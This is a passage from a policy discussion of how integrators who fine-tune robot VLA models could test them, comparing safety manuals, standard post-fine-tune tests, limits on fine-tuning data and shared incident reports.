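- **Replaying stored cases.** *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) studies AI agents that operate desktop software. A new test of one skill takes two to four model requests per task, while having the new model reread stored images takes one. An integrator could similarly feed old camera images of a hand in the tray to the new weights and check the first movement commands. It would still need trials on the arm, because later images depend on what the arm does.
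- **Testing pairs of conditions.** Suppose the integrator varies the part, glove, lighting, hand position and moment of arrival, with four options for each. That makes 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests include every possible pair of options. *OGAM* (2026) uses pairwise testing to choose instructions for VLAs, and warns that no finite set of tests can cover everything a robot may be told. A failure that needs three conditions at once could also slip through.

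Integrators may lack expertise as well as money. IET's *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment* concludes that engineers have to evaluate AI robots statistically, with explicit confidence levels and representative data. A ten-person firm that is good at grippers and wiring may have nobody who can design such a test. Making the integrator fully responsible and giving modifiers separate duties both depend on that skill, so either approach needs someone else to provide a ready-made procedure.

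### Four measures compared

| Measure | Who does most of the work | What it could do about the bracket | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety manual for the model | Developer | Warn that the model does not hold back near hands | Describes the weights before fine-tuning |
| Standard test after every fine-tune | Developer or standards body writes it, integrator runs it | Reveal the problem before delivery | Misses hazards that are not in the test |
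| Limits on permitted fine-tuning | Developer sets them, integrator follows them | Require demonstrations with hands in them | Hard to enforce for open weights |
| Shared incident reports | Factory, integrator and developer | Warn other factories after the first near miss | Somebody has to be in danger first |

The standard test would probably help integrators most. It works even if the developer never sees the new weights, and it gives small firms a procedure they could not easily design themselves. Williams and colleagues propose something similar in their guidance, which would have developers supply or recommend ways to test modified models. DeepSync's *AI in Robotics* (2026), a European policy brief, also recommends safety benchmarks. To stop integrators from training models specifically for the test, whoever writes it could fix the types of situation but let each integrator choose new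 hands, gloves and positions.

The developer should provide a safety manual so that the integrator knows which extra tests to add. The manual should state the conditions of the developer's tests, which failures occurred and how often, and which software settings the results depend on. The developer could disclose failure rates without revealing how it trained the model.

Limits on the content of fine-tuning data would do more than limits on computing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a cap at 10% of the computing used for the original model. For a VLA that took 3.2 × 10^22 operations to train, the cap would be 3.2 × 10^21, about a hundred times what the example integrator uses, so it wouldn't restrict that integrator. A limit on content could require the demonstrations to include people if people will work beside the arm. A developer can't enforce this rule for open weights, but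 it can say that its published results don't apply if the rule isn't followed.

Shared incident reports matter most for rare faults that many cells inherit. If the arm drops parts when it sees a high-visibility vest, one factory might see this only once every 17 shifts and assume it was chance. A hundred such factories would together see about six cases per shift, and a common database could reveal the pattern within days. Meyers and colleagues point to similar existing systems for software vulnerabilities and aviation safety, and suggest that model-sharing platforms could pass on warnings. Platforms could reach at least some of the integrators that an open-weight developer doesn't know about.

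The reports have to identify the original model, the fine-tuned version and what the cameras recorded, or nobody will be able to connect the cases. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes checking this before release. For a sample of safety-critical events, every field needed to reconstruct the event must be present and verified, and the team must complete a practice reconstruction within a set time. An integrator could run this check on one near miss, staged with a dummy hand, before delivering the cell.
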